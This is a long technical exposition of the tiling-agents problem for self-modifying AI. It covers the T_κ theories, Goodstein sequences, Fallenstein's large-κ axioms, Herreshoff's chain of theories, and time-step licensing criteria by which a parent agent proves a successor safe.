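First, T_κ with κ = 1 proves everything T+1 proves. We only need to derive the axioms "if T proves φ, then φ" for κ-free φ. Suppose T proves φ. Then T_κ proves φ, since it contains T. Because κ > 0, φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. This is φ itself, since φ contains no κ.

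Conversely, if T_κ and κ = 1 prove a κ-free sentence, we can replace κ with 1 throughout the proof. The extra axiom becomes 1 = 1, and each new axiom of T_κ becomes "if 1 > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ with 0 in place of κ". T+1 proves this because if T_κ proves φ, then by the zero rule T proves φ with 0 in place of κ, and T+1 trusts T. So every axiom in the proof becomes a theorem of T+1, and T+1 proves the conclusion, which is unchanged because it contains no κ.

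For every n, T_κ with κ = n proves exactly the κ-free sentences that T+n proves. The proof is by induction. Suppose the claim holds for n, along with an "n rule" that works like the zero rule: if T_κ proves φ, then T+n proves φ with n in place of κ. Both directions of the claim then carry over to n + 1.

To show that T_κ with κ = n + 1 proves everything T+(n+1) proves, suppose that T+n proves a κ-free φ. By the result for n, T_κ proves "if κ = n, then φ". Because κ > 0, the schema then gives "if κ − 1 = n, then φ". Since κ = n + 1, κ − 1 is n, and φ follows. This proves the axiom "if T+n proves φ, then φ".

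For the other direction, replacing κ with n + 1 turns the new axioms into "if T_κ proves φ, then φ with n in place of κ". T+(n+1) proves this from the rule for n and its trust in T+n. The same replacement turns any proof of φ in T_κ into a proof in T+(n+1) of φ with n + 1 in place of κ, which gives the rule for n + 1.

Assuming κ ≥ n instead of κ = n makes no difference to which κ-free sentences T_κ proves. The same derivation works with "at least" in place of "equals", so T_κ with κ ≥ 3, for example, proves every theorem of T+3. It proves no other κ-free sentences, because anything that follows from κ ≥ 3 also follows from κ = 3.

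T_κ built on PA is therefore one step weaker than PA_K, which matches PA(1) with no assumption about K.

### Goodstein sequences

The difference between what T_κ proves outright and what it proves when κ > 0 is easiest to see with a theorem of arithmetic.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents, and any exponents in those exponents, written the same way. Changing every 2 into a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. Writing that number in powers of 3, changing every 3 into a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after, and the sequence continues this way, stopping if it reaches 0.

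The sequence starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4, which is 2 to the power 2, begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83. It keeps growing for a very long time, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits.

In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that every such sequence ends at 0. His proof replaces the base at each stage with the infinite ordinal ω. The resulting ordinals decrease at every step, even when the numbers in the sequence grow, so the sequence has to end. PA can carry out a version of this proof for any particular starting number, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it can't prove the result for all starting numbers at once.

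Let T be PA, then, and let φ(x) be the sentence "the Goodstein sequence from x ends". T_κ can reason as follows:

1. For every x, PA proves φ(x).
2. So for every x, T_κ proves φ(x), because T_κ contains PA.
3. So if κ > 0, then φ(x) for every x.

Line 3 is the schema applied to φ(x), which doesn't contain κ. Line 1 is itself a theorem of PA. Goodstein's argument gives a recipe that turns any x into a proof of φ(x), and PA can prove, without following any sequence to its end, that the recipe always works. For each x, one could also prove φ(x) by writing out the whole sequence until it reaches 0, but to conclude in PA that every x has such a proof, one would already have to prove in PA that every sequence reaches 0.

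So T_κ proves "if κ > 0, every Goodstein sequence ends". It does not prove the conclusion alone. The conclusion doesn't mention κ, so if T_κ proved it, PA would too, and PA doesn't. PA+1 does prove the conclusion, since it trusts PA and can go from line 1 straight to "φ(x) for every x".

This could affect what an agent does. Suppose the agent that looks after the tank considers opening the valve and running a program that takes a number from a passer-by, computes the Goodstein sequence that starts from it, and closes the valve when the sequence reaches 0. The valve will eventually close for any number. An agent with PA+1 can prove this and may go ahead. An agent with T_κ built on PA can prove only that the valve will close if κ > 0, so it does nothing if its licensing criterion requires a proof with no condition on κ.

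A criterion that mentions κ can be easier to satisfy. When an agent has to prove that something is safe for κ steps, the case κ = 0 is trivial, so the agent can assume κ > 0 in the rest of the proof. Under that assumption, it can use Goodstein's theorem. T_κ therefore lacks only the unconditional theorem, and how much this limits an agent depends on what its criterion requires it to prove.

### Whether strength is lost

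Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remark that T_κ lacks "reflectively coherent quantified belief". Roughly, an agent has this if, once it is convinced that its own theory proves φ(n) for every n, it can conclude that φ(n) is true for every n. In the Goodstein example, T_κ proves that it proves φ(n) for every n, but it can derive only that if κ > 0, then φ(n) is true for every n.

As a complaint against T_κ in particular, this is rather unfair, because no consistent theory within the reach of Gödel's theorems can always take the step. Let S be any such theory, and let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can argue as follows:

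1. If n does not code such a proof, S can establish this by calculation, so S proves φ(n).
2. If n does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n).
3. So for every n, S proves φ(n).

If S could now conclude "φ(n) for every n", it would have proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. T_κ has at least a conditional form of this step, which PA lacks.

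The paper also claims that its methods let agents tile "without loss of mathematical strength". The claim holds for T_κ if one compares each agent with its successor, because both have the same axioms and therefore the same theorems. This is an improvement on the countdown. If designers who accept PA+1000 take it as the base theory T and add κ, every agent in the line keeps all the theorems of PA+1000.

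The claim looks weaker once κ has a definite value. With κ = 7, the parent's theory has the strength of T+7. The parent's axioms imply that what its successor proves is true when κ is read as 6, so the parent can treat the successor's theorems as no stronger than those of T+6. If the successor proves "if κ ≥ 3, then φ" and the parent never sees the proof, the parent can conclude only "if κ ≥ 4, then φ". The two agents' theories are equally strong, but the parent must still treat the successor's theorems as one level weaker when it reasons about them.

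T_κ does not let an agent go beyond the base theory its designers chose. It cannot prove the soundness schema of T without assuming κ > 0. If T_κ proved "if T proves φ, then φ" for some κ-free φ, T would prove it too, so by Löb's theorem T would already prove φ. A person who accepts PA can move on to PA+1 and PA+2, but an agent with T_κ built on PA can do so only under assumptions about κ, such as κ ≥ 1 for PA+1 and κ ≥ 2 for PA+2, and T_κ proves neither assumption.

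## Adding axioms that say κ is large

The obvious remedy is to add the missing assumptions as axioms. Fallenstein suggested this in a note at the end of *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, when the theory was still PA_K. Roughly, a sentence is provable in PA_K if it is provable in PA(n) for every n, so the weakest of these theories limits what PA_K can prove. Fallenstein wanted a variant in which a sentence need only be provable in PA(n) for every n above some m, and got it by adding the axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on, one for each ordinary number.

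The same move works for T_κ:

> The large-κ theory is T_κ plus the axioms κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2, and so on without end.

The trust schema does not change, and the T_κ in it still refers to the old theory, without the new axioms. The consistency of the large-κ theory depends on this.

### What the new axioms add

With the added assumption κ ≥ n, T_κ proves the same κ-free sentences as T+n. The large-κ theory includes this assumption for every n, so it proves everything that any of the theories T+n proves, as Fallenstein wanted. It proves no other κ-free sentences. Any proof uses only finitely many of the new axioms, and if the strongest of them is κ > m, then T+(m+1) proves the conclusion. The κ-free theorems of the large-κ theory are therefore those of T+ω, the union of all the theories T+n.

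Let T be PA again. T_κ proved only that every Goodstein sequence ends if κ > 0. The large-κ theory proves this unconditionally, so the agent with the tank may now open the valve and let a passer-by choose the starting number. In Quirrell's game, a player with the large-κ theory can accept AI(5), which AI_K had to turn down. The axiom κ > 5 is enough to derive the soundness schema of PA(5), and therefore to prove that AI(5) is safe.

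The new axioms also remove a small difference between two versions of Fallenstein's PA_K. According to another note in the same post, it would be more natural for PA_K to trust PA(K−1) than PA(K). This change would reduce its K-free theorems from those of PA(1) to those of PA. Once K is larger than every numeral, both versions prove every theorem of every PA(n).

### Why the theory is consistent

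Fallenstein argues for consistency using the compactness theorem. Any finite set of the large-κ theory's axioms contains only finitely many of the new ones. If κ > m is the strongest of these, they all hold when κ is m + 1. The trust axioms also hold, because they hold for every standard value of κ. So each finite set of axioms has a model, and by compactness the whole theory has one.

The university notes *Integers can be infinite* prove a similar result for PA without mentioning models. They add a constant a to PA, with the axioms a ≠ 0, a ≠ 1, a ≠ 2 and so on. Suppose this theory is inconsistent. The proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many of the new axioms, say those up to a ≠ k. No other axiom constrains a, so we can replace a with a variable y throughout. PA would then prove that every number y is one of 0, 1, ..., k, but PA also proves that k + 1 is not one of these. So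 if PA is consistent, the theory with a is too.

That argument needs only the consistency of PA. Proving the large-κ theory consistent requires a stronger assumption, because κ also occurs in the trust axioms. Replacing κ with m + 1 in a proof turns those axioms into claims about what T_κ proves, which T may be unable to prove. T+(m+1) can prove them, so a contradiction in the large-κ theory would become a contradiction in T+(m+1). The large-κ theory is therefore consistent exactly when every T+n is. The consistency of T alone is not enough. If the base theory is PA plus "PA is not consistent", T_κ proves κ = 0, so adding even κ > 0 produces a contradiction.

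### A theory with no standard model and no false arithmetic

No standard number satisfies all the new axioms, because each standard number n violates κ > n. Every model of the large-κ theory therefore interprets κ as a nonstandard number, whereas T_κ has a standard model for each value 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The large-κ theory has only nonstandard models, as does PA plus "PA is not consistent". An agent using the latter opened the valve and waited for a search that never ends. The large-κ theory does not have this problem, and the paper explains why.

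Let φ be any theorem of the large-κ theory, and let κ > m be the strongest new axiom in its proof. Everything the proof relies on is true of the ordinary numbers when κ is any standard number above m, so φ is true for all those values of κ. If φ doesn't contain κ, its truth doesn't depend on the value of κ, so φ is true of the ordinary numbers.

So each theorem is true in some standard interpretations, but no standard interpretation makes all the theorems true. "κ > 7" is true when κ is at least 8, and "κ > 1000" when κ is at least 1001, but every value of κ makes some axiom false.

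The large-κ theory is ω-inconsistent, because it proves κ ≠ 0, κ ≠ 1, κ ≠ 2 and so on for every numeral, but also proves that some number equals κ. An ω-inconsistent theory in the plain language of arithmetic proves something false. In the large-κ theory, this problem is confined to sentences that contain κ.

Even those sentences are safe to act on if read correctly. Suppose a player in Quirrell's game finds a proof in the large-κ theory that program p is safe for κ steps. Then, for some m, p is safe for n steps for every standard n above m. A program that is safe for arbitrarily many steps is safe, so the player makes no mistake by accepting p. Similarly, if the agent with the tank could prove that the search for a contradiction in PA ends within κ steps, the search would end within m + 1 steps for some standard m. The search never ends, so no such proof exists.

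### When the trust schema covers the new axioms

T_κ gets its ability to approve copies of itself from a schema that refers to T_κ. One would like the enlarged theory to have the same property. Let S be a theory that contains T and has this schema instead:

> If κ > 0 and S proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

If S also has the single axiom κ > 0, it is inconsistent, because the schema for the sentence 0 = 1 then lets S prove its own consistency. T_κ must not prove κ > 0 for the same reason.

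With all the axioms κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on, S contradicts itself even more directly. (This calculation is also worked out here.) The schema allows a variable, so let φ(x) be "κ > x". For every x, "κ > x" is an axiom of S, and S can prove this because axioms of this kind can be recognized by their form alone. The schema then gives κ − 1 > x for every x. Since κ is itself a number, we can take x to be κ, which gives κ − 1 > κ.

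The large-κ theory avoids both arguments because its schema refers only to T_κ, which does not prove κ > x for any x. The large-κ theory does prove that T_κ is consistent, using the axiom κ > 0, but T_κ is a different theory, so this is no more remarkable than PA+1 proving PA consistent.

### The objection of 2012

The commenter vi21maobk9vp suspected that Fallenstein's proposal was inconsistent as soon as it appeared. The objection starts from two facts about the original PA_K.

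If K > 0, then PA(K) contains PA(1). PA_K trusts PA(K), so it proves "K = 0 or PA(1) is consistent".

PA_K also proves that if PA_K proves C, then for every n, PA(n+1) proves C with n in place of K. Taking C to be 0 = 1 and n to be 0 shows that if PA_K is inconsistent, so is PA(1).

Together these give "K = 0 or PA_K is consistent". The commenter argued that a version of PA_K with the axiom K > 10 could rule out K = 0 and would therefore prove its own consistency.

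Fallenstein replied that the translation no longer works once the new axioms are present. A proof that uses K > 10 is of no use with 3 in place of K, because it then relies on 3 > 10. What remains is a weaker statement:

> If the enlarged theory proves C, then there is some m such that, for every n ≥ m, PA(n+1) proves C with n in place of K.

One can take m to be any number larger than every k for which the proof of C uses the axiom K > k.

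The reply leaves out a short step. By the weaker statement, a contradiction in the enlarged theory would produce a contradiction in PA(m+1) for some m. The enlarged theory trusts PA(K), so it can rule out a contradiction in PA(m+1) if m is less than K, but it cannot prove that m is less than K. Its axioms put K above each standard number, with a separate axiom for each, but the theory knows m only as "some number", and in a nonstandard model m may be as large as K or larger. We also cannot add the assumption that m is standard, because no formula of arithmetic defines the standard numbers. The objection therefore fails, and the enlarged theory does not prove itself consistent.

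The commenter still thought the note was easy to misread as describing a contradictory system, and Fallenstein added a warning to the note with a link to the discussion.

### Whether an agent can pass the axioms on

A theory with the new axioms must be consistent and prove more than T_κ. It must also let an agent approve a successor with the same theory, since that was the reason for introducing κ. Fallenstein was still repairing the proof for AI_K at the time, and explicitly put off the question of whether it would work for a player with the new axioms. I worked out the rest of this part for this report.

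Suppose parent and successor both play Quirrell's game with the large-κ theory, and each accepts a program if it can prove that the program is safe for κ steps. The parent reasons as follows about a program p that the successor accepts:

1. The large-κ theory proves "p is safe for κ steps".
2. The proof uses finitely many of the new axioms, so for some m, T_κ proves "if κ > m, then p is safe for κ steps".
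3. By the trust schema, if κ − 1 > m, then p is safe for κ − 1 steps.

To get the second half of line 3, the parent has to show κ − 1 > m. If it knew that m was 40, for example, it could use the axiom κ > 41. But it is reasoning about proofs it has not seen, and it knows only that some m exists. It would have to prove κ − 1 > m for every m, which is false when m is κ. The commenter's objection failed because of the same gap. If the parent could prove that m is always small enough, the theory could prove its own consistency.

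No cleverer argument can prove this player safe for κ steps. Suppose its search has no limit, and consider a program that self-destructs at once. If the large-κ theory were inconsistent, it would prove that this program is safe for κ steps, and the player would accept it and lose, so the player would not be safe for 2 steps. Given the axiom κ > 1, a proof that the player is safe for κ steps would therefore yield a proof that the large-κ theory is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The same holds for PA_K with Fallenstein's extra axioms. Limiting the search doesn't help, because Fallenstein wanted a proof that doesn't depend on how many theorems the player examines, and such a proof would also work for a player with no limit.

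Limiting the search to the first 3^^^3 theorems does not give a parent the axiom it needs to trust a successor with the same limit. If the successor examines only those theorems, there is a largest number M such that one of their proofs uses the axiom κ > M, and the parent needs only κ > M + 1 to trust them all. But the parent examines the same theorems, and all of them are true when κ is M + 1, so κ > M + 1 is not among them. A parent that searches much further than its successor might find the axiom, but then each successor has to search less than the one before. With T_κ, by contrast, a player could hand over to a copy that searches longer.

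The parent can instead approve a successor that uses plain T_κ. Line 1 then concerns a proof in T_κ and does not involve m, so the schema directly implies that p is safe for κ − 1 steps. The successor can approve further players with T_κ for as long as the game lasts. However, the extra axioms are lost after one step, along with the theorems of T+1, T+2 and the rest.

The parent can make them last longer by choosing a number in advance. If the successor uses T_κ with the one additional axiom κ > 5000, then m is at most 5000, and the parent can use κ > 5001. The successor can then approve one with κ > 4999, which can approve one with κ > 4998, and so on until only T_κ is left. This is the old countdown from T+5001, except that the line of players can continue with T_κ after the countdown ends.

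The calculation settles Fallenstein's question only for players that act on a proof of "p is safe for κ steps". It leaves open whether an agent could pass the axioms on under a different licensing criterion, such as one that relies on an oracle outside the theory for the fact that κ > m.

### Herreshoff's chain of theories

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to make trust last for ever that does not use κ, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper presents it alongside T_κ. It uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which trusts the next on a condition. Call the theories U_0, U_1, U_2 and so on. The condition at n can be that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, the standard set theory. U_n is then PA plus the following axiom for each formula φ:

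> If n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then: if U_(n+1) proves φ, then φ.

For each particular n, PA can prove the condition by calculation, so U_0 trusts U_1, U_1 trusts U_2, and so on. PA cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. An agent with U_0 can build a successor with U_1, and every later agent can do the same with the next theory in the sequence.

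The drawback is that these theories are false. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes them as consistent but unsound. A short argument using Löb's theorem, worked out here, gives a false sentence that they all prove. Let A be "ZFC is inconsistent", and let B be "every theory in the sequence proves A".

1. Suppose PA proves B. Every U_n contains PA, so U_n proves in particular that U_(n+1) proves A.
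2. U_n can now argue by cases. If the condition holds at n, U_n trusts U_(n+1), so A is true. If the condition fails at n, then n codes a contradiction in ZFC, so A is true again.
3. So U_n proves A. Since n could be any number, B is true.

PA can carry out these steps, so it proves "if PA proves B, then B". By Löb's theorem, PA proves B, and B is true because everything PA proves is true. Every theory in the sequence therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent. An agent using any of these theories would open the valve, start a search for a contradiction in ZFC, and expect the search to end.

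The chain is more like the large-κ theory than their definitions suggest. Suppose the condition first failed at some number c. The trust axioms of U_c would then hold trivially, so U_c would be no stronger than PA. The theory before it would be PA+1, the one before that PA+2, and U_0 would be PA+c. In a model of these theories there is such a c, and it is nonstandard, because no ordinary number codes a contradiction in ZFC. So U_0 is in effect the start of a countdown from a number larger than all ordinary ones, and c plays the role of κ.

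The two theories describe that number differently. In the chain, c is defined in ordinary arithmetic as the smallest code of a contradiction in ZFC, and the claim that such a number exists is false. In the large-κ theory, the number has a new name, κ, and is described only as larger than 0, 1, 2 and so on, so removing κ from the language leaves no false claim. By compactness, the large-κ theory has models in which every true κ-free sentence of arithmetic holds, whereas "ZFC is inconsistent" is true in every model of U_0.

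The theorem Yudkowsky reported on infinite series of theories applies to Herreshoff's chain, so the chain's theories have only nonstandard models. In the plain language of arithmetic, such a theory must prove something false, because otherwise the ordinary numbers would be a model of it. The theorem does not apply to T_κ, because T_κ's trust depends on κ > 0, and κ really can be 0. In Herreshoff's chain the condition never fails in reality, so every theory in the sequence trusts the next one.

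The large-κ theory has only nonstandard models, but not because of the theorem. It trusts T_κ on κ-free sentences unconditionally, and the series ends there because T_κ does not trust even T unless κ > 0. The countdown from κ > 5000 takes more steps to reach T_κ, but it is also finite.

Fallenstein's 2013 note, on joint work with Paul Christiano, keeps an endless series of theories and gives up part of the trust instead. The nth theory is PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then the next theory is consistent". The next theory is consistent, so the axiom is true, and therefore all these theories are true of the ordinary natural numbers.

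Fallenstein proves their consistency with the countdown from c. If ZFC were inconsistent, there would be a first n at which the condition fails, and the theory at n would be equivalent to PA. The one before it would be equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on back to the first. ZFC proves all of these consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, the first theory in the series is consistent. Now suppose the first theory were inconsistent. ZFC would prove this too, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent.

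Consistency is a weaker guarantee than soundness, but it is enough for some goals. If a claim of the form "every number passes this check" is false, some number fails the check, and PA can verify the failure by calculation. A consistent theory that contains PA therefore never proves a false claim of this form. Fallenstein's example is the goal of not destroying the world, provided that a bounded calculation can determine whether the world still exists at any given time. "The valve will close again one day" does not have this form, and a consistent theory can prove it even when it is false.

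Each theory in this series is at most as strong as the one before it. Fallenstein shows that the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals, a common measure of mathematical strength, can decrease only finitely many times, because a descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the series has the same ordinal as PA, but had not had time to check.

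## Agents that prove their actions safe for κ time steps

Quirrell's game is played in rounds, so a player can count the steps for which a program is safe. The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper have no rounds, so the paper uses time steps instead. Time is discrete, and each time step can be one step of the program that runs the toy world.

Let OK(s) abbreviate "at time s, the goal or the default outcome holds". For the agent with the tank, this could be "the valve is shut at time s". The licensing criterion is then:

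> An agent may take action b at time t only if T_κ proves that if b happens at time t, then OK(s) holds for every time s up to t + κ.

The criterion avoids Yudkowsky's objection to self-quoting programs because it has no special rule for building successors. The agent applies the same test to every action, whether it is turning a valve, rewriting its own code or building a copy of itself out of transistors.

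The criterion suits goals that must hold at every moment. Goals with no deadline, such as eventually completing an important task, pose a further problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that naive approaches can let an agent put off such a task forever.

### The parent's proof

Suppose the parent can build a successor at time t, and the successor will take at most one action. By inspecting the successor's program and the world around it, the parent can establish the following in T_κ:

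- The successor acts at least one tick after the parent builds it, if it acts at all.
- OK(s) holds at every time s before the successor acts. If the successor never acts, OK(s) holds at all times.
- The successor uses the same criterion. It takes an action c at time u only if T_κ proves "if c happens at time u, then OK(s) for every s up to u + κ".

The parent has to prove that if it builds the successor at time t, then OK(s) holds for every s up to t + κ. It can do so by cases.

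If κ = 0, only the times up to t matter. The successor cannot act before t + 1, so OK(s) holds at all of them.

If κ > 0 and the successor takes some action c at time u, the parent argues as follows:

1. T_κ proves: if c happens at time u, then OK(s) for every s ≤ u + κ.
2. Since κ > 0, the trust schema applies. So if c happens at time u, then OK(s) for every s ≤ u + κ − 1.
3. c does happen at time u, so OK(s) for every s ≤ u + κ − 1.
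4. The successor acts at least one tick after t, so u ≥ t + 1, and therefore u + κ − 1 ≥ t + κ.
5. So OK(s) for every s ≤ t + κ.

If κ > 0 and the successor never acts, OK(s) holds at all times, and in particular up to t + κ.

This covers every case, so the criterion allows the parent to build the successor. In symbols, with "c@u" for "c happens at time u", the step from line 1 to line 2 is this instance of the schema:

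> κ > 0 → ( □(c@u → ∀s ≤ u+κ: OK(s)) → (c@u → ∀s ≤ u+κ−1: OK(s)) )

Replacing κ with κ − 1 changes only the time limit, because neither c@u nor OK(s) contains κ. The instance must also hold for all c and u at once, since the parent doesn't know what the successor will do or when. The schema allows this because it admits a variable, and a single number can code both the action and the time.

The parent never finds out which action c is. It could be turning the valve or building another successor, which the second agent approves by the same argument. As in Quirrell's game, the successor may also search far more theorems than the parent.

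The successor acts one tick after it is built, which makes up for the lowering of κ in line 2. If it could act at time t itself, line 3 would give OK(s) only up to t + κ − 1, one tick short of what the parent must prove. Even a successor running on a fast computer needs a tick before it can act, as long as a tick is the shortest step in the world's program. The rounds in Quirrell's game created the same delay, since a program accepted in one round could choose only in the next.

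The other assumptions matter too. Suppose building the successor draws so much power that the valve springs open for a moment. The successor's theorem about its own action is then no help if κ is 0 or the successor never acts. If the successor acted on proofs in a stronger theory than T_κ, line 1 would fail, because T_κ might not prove what the successor had proved.

### An example with κ = 3

Suppose κ is 3 and the parent builds its successor at time 10. The parent then needs to prove OK(s) up to time 13. If the successor acts at time 11, it has proved OK(s) up to time 11 + κ, which is 14. The schema lets the parent rely on this theorem only with κ − 1 in place of κ, so the parent can conclude OK(s) up to 11 + 2 = 13, which is as far as it needs.

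If the successor instead waits until time 20, it has not acted by time 13, and nothing goes wrong before it acts. If it acted at time 10, the parent could rely on its theorem only up to time 12.

The successor's action at time 11 may be to build a third agent, which builds a fourth at time 12. All these agents run the same program with the same axioms, but we can follow how the theorem of each supports the one before when κ is 3 for the first agent:

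| The agent acts at time | Value of κ at which its theorem has to hold | The theorem covers times up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 13 | 0 | 13 |

Each time κ falls by one, the clock advances by at least one, so the guarantee always reaches time 13. In the last row of the table, the fourth agent's theorem covers only times up to the moment it acts, and the agent doesn't need to trust a fifth. The agent at time 13 still has all of T_κ, and its proof has to cover κ = 3 and κ = 3000 as well as κ = 0. In the countdown from T+3, by contrast, the last agent has fewer axioms than its predecessors and cannot approve a successor.

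The 3 in this example is only for our benefit. Each agent tries to prove sentences that contain the symbol κ, but its program never computes κ, reads its value, or waits for κ ticks to pass. An agent could not discover the value later either, because no measurement of the tank or the valve gives any information about it.

An agent therefore cannot take advantage of a small κ. For example, it cannot install a device that keeps the valve shut for a million ticks and then opens it, because T_κ cannot prove that κ is less than a million.

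### Why a licensed action is safe at all times

The agent proves only that its action is safe up to time t + κ, but we can conclude from outside T_κ that the action is safe at every time. Suppose T_κ proves that if b happens at time t, then OK(s) holds for every s up to t + κ. The axioms of T_κ are true when κ is any standard number n, so this theorem is too. With n = 3000, for example, it covers times up to t + 3000. Every future time is some standard number of steps away, so we can choose an n large enough to cover it. OK(s) therefore holds at every time s if the agent takes action b.

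The agent cannot make this argument itself, because T_κ cannot prove that all its own axioms are true. The following example, worked out here with PA as the base theory, shows how an action can be safe forever even though the agent cannot prove it.

The action is to start a machine that searches for a contradiction in PA and opens the valve if it finds one. An agent that used PA and required a proof that the valve stays shut for ever would have to refuse, since such a proof would establish the consistency of PA. An agent that uses T_κ can argue by cases. If κ = 0, only the times up to t matter, and the machine has not had time to open the valve. If κ > 0, T_κ is consistent, so PA is too, and the machine never finds a contradiction. In both cases the valve stays shut up to t + κ, so the agent may start the machine. The valve does stay shut for ever, but T_κ built on PA doesn't prove this.

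The argument from outside also works for an action allowed by the large-κ theory, for the same reason as in Quirrell's game. If the strongest new axiom in the proof is κ > 7, the proof doesn't apply to readings with κ up to 7. It still shows that the action is safe at every time step, because the readings with larger κ cover the early steps too.

### Passing on the axioms that say κ is large

Players in Quirrell's game could not pass the large-κ theory to a successor, because the parent did not know which axiom κ > m the successor's proof would use. When the criterion counts time steps, a delay solves this. The solution is worked out here and does not come from the 2013 paper.

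Suppose the successor uses the large-κ theory but must follow one more rule. It may act on a proof that uses the axiom κ > m only if at least m + 2 ticks have passed since its parent built it. To use κ > 5, for example, it has to wait 7 ticks.

Suppose the successor acts at time u, and the strongest new axiom in its proof is κ > 5. Then u is at least t + 7. If u is later than t + κ, the successor acts after the period that the parent has to guarantee. Otherwise, κ is at least 7, so κ − 1 > 5, and the parent can rely on the successor's theorem up to u + κ − 1, as before.

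The parent doesn't need to know that m is 5. For any m, if u is no later than t + κ, then:

> κ ≥ u − t ≥ m + 2, so κ − 1 ≥ m + 1 > m.

T_κ can prove this for all m at once, so a parent needs none of the new axioms to approve a successor that has them all. That successor can approve another of the same kind, whose waiting time starts again from zero. This gives an infinite sequence of agents, each of which can eventually use every theorem of T+1, T+2 and so on.

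Gödel's theorem does not forbid this. A player in Quirrell's game can search without limit in a single round, so proving it safe for even two steps requires proving that its theory contains no contradiction. Here the parent proves only that the successor will do no harm up to t + κ, which implies at most that the successor won't act on a contradiction within that time.

The waiting rule is a minor restriction in practice. An agent that wrote numbers in unary, one stroke per tick, would take at least m ticks just to write down the axiom κ > m.

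### What κ could mean to an agent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not regard T_κ as a sensible set of beliefs. κ had acquired the nickname "the number of ineffable mystery", and the paper's own objections fit it. We read a theorem about κ as a claim about any number we like, which is how we know that a licensed action is safe forever. But the agent reasons as though κ were one particular finite number, with no account of which number it is or what it measures.

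Another objection in the paper is that an agent is not allowed to act on a theorem proved by an identical machine outside it. Suppose such a machine searches for proofs in T_κ and reports at time 10 that opening a certain drain is safe up to time 10 + κ. If the machine prints the proof, the agent can check it and open the drain. If the machine prints only the result, the agent knows that T_κ proves that opening the drain is safe up to 10 + κ, because it knows the machine works correctly. But from this it can conclude only that, if κ > 0, opening the drain is safe up to 10 + κ − 1. The agent needs safety up to 10 + κ, so it is not allowed to open the drain.

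The agent may not take the computer's advice, but by the parent's proof it may connect the computer to the drain and let the computer decide at time 11. The computer is then a successor, and the one-tick delay is enough for the proof to go through. This makes the agent's position even odder, because a person who trusted the computer enough to hand over the controls would also trust what it printed.

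This counts against T_κ by the 2013 paper's own standard that an agent should think of itself as part of the world. An agent that fully met this standard would treat two identical proof searches alike, wherever they took place. The agent with T_κ treats its successors and its other actions alike, but it still believes a theorem more firmly when it has found the proof itself.

κ can be treated as part of what the agent wants instead of what it believes. This makes the number less mysterious, because it then sets a deadline, and a deadline doesn't have to be true. The table above fits this reading. An agent at time 10 that wants things to go well for 3 more ticks has the same deadline as an agent at time 11 that wants them to go well for 2 more. On this reading, κ falls because less time remains, not because the agent has less confidence in its successor.

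Reading κ as a number of time steps fits the licensing criterion better than it fits the axioms. T_κ built on PA proves that if κ > 0, then PA is consistent, even though PA's consistency has nothing to do with how far ahead an agent cares. If κ is a deadline, it is hard to see why an agent that cares about the next time step should know more arithmetic than one that doesn't. So κ has to be part of the agent's reasoning as well as its goal.

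Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compare T_κ with Dan Willard's self-verifying systems, which deal with the same theorems in another way. Willard constructed consistent theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem does not apply to them because they are too weak to carry out the coding it depends on. They take subtraction and division as basic and do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Adding true claims of the form "every number passes this check" still does not make such a theory inconsistent.

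Willard's systems thus give up some arithmetic to trust themselves unconditionally, whereas T_κ keeps the arithmetic and makes the trust conditional. The schema of T_κ also lets a parent agent conclude, with κ lowered, that its successor's action is good. A proof that the successor's theory is consistent is not generally enough for that conclusion.

### How much the construction was meant to achieve

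The LessWrong post that announced the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, warned that the draft was unreviewed and might contain mathematical errors, and conceded that its content was very far from how a realistic AI would work. The post defended the work by comparing it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Someone who can do that is still a long way from building Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, but someone who can't is confused about chess.

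The post also argued for starting with proofs because independent risks accumulate over repeated self-modifications. If each modification has a one in a thousand risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand modifications is about 63 per cent. Proofs from true axioms add no such risk, however many modifications the agent makes.

A commenter was not convinced that this model of self-modification was the one to study. There might be 10^10 others equally likely to resemble a real AI, and the commenter thought work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. The reply was that a precise model lets people say exactly what it cannot do. That seems right about κ at least. We can state the objection about the computer on the desk, down to the missing tick, only because someone wrote down a criterion and a proof.

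The paper also considers two extensions that κ does not settle. One adds sensors, so the parent must trust conclusions that the successor will draw from readings the parent has never seen. The paper expresses this in the set theory ZF. To trust a successor that uses ZF, the parent needs a stronger theory, and its own parent needs a stronger one still, so the countdown returns. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought κ would probably help here too, but did not write out a proof.

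The other extension replaces proof with probability, which causes more trouble. Logic is monotonic, meaning that a proof remains a proof when an agent learns something new, but new evidence can change a probability. An agent may judge a valve 99 per cent likely to hold, then look at the hinge and lower the figure to 5 per cent. A parent that trusts its successor's estimate must therefore worry about what the successor has yet to see. An agent also needs a rule for acting on its estimates. The announcement described maximization as impossible for a bounded agent and settling for anything good enough as too weak a rule, and the κ criterion determines only which actions are allowed, not which of them is best.

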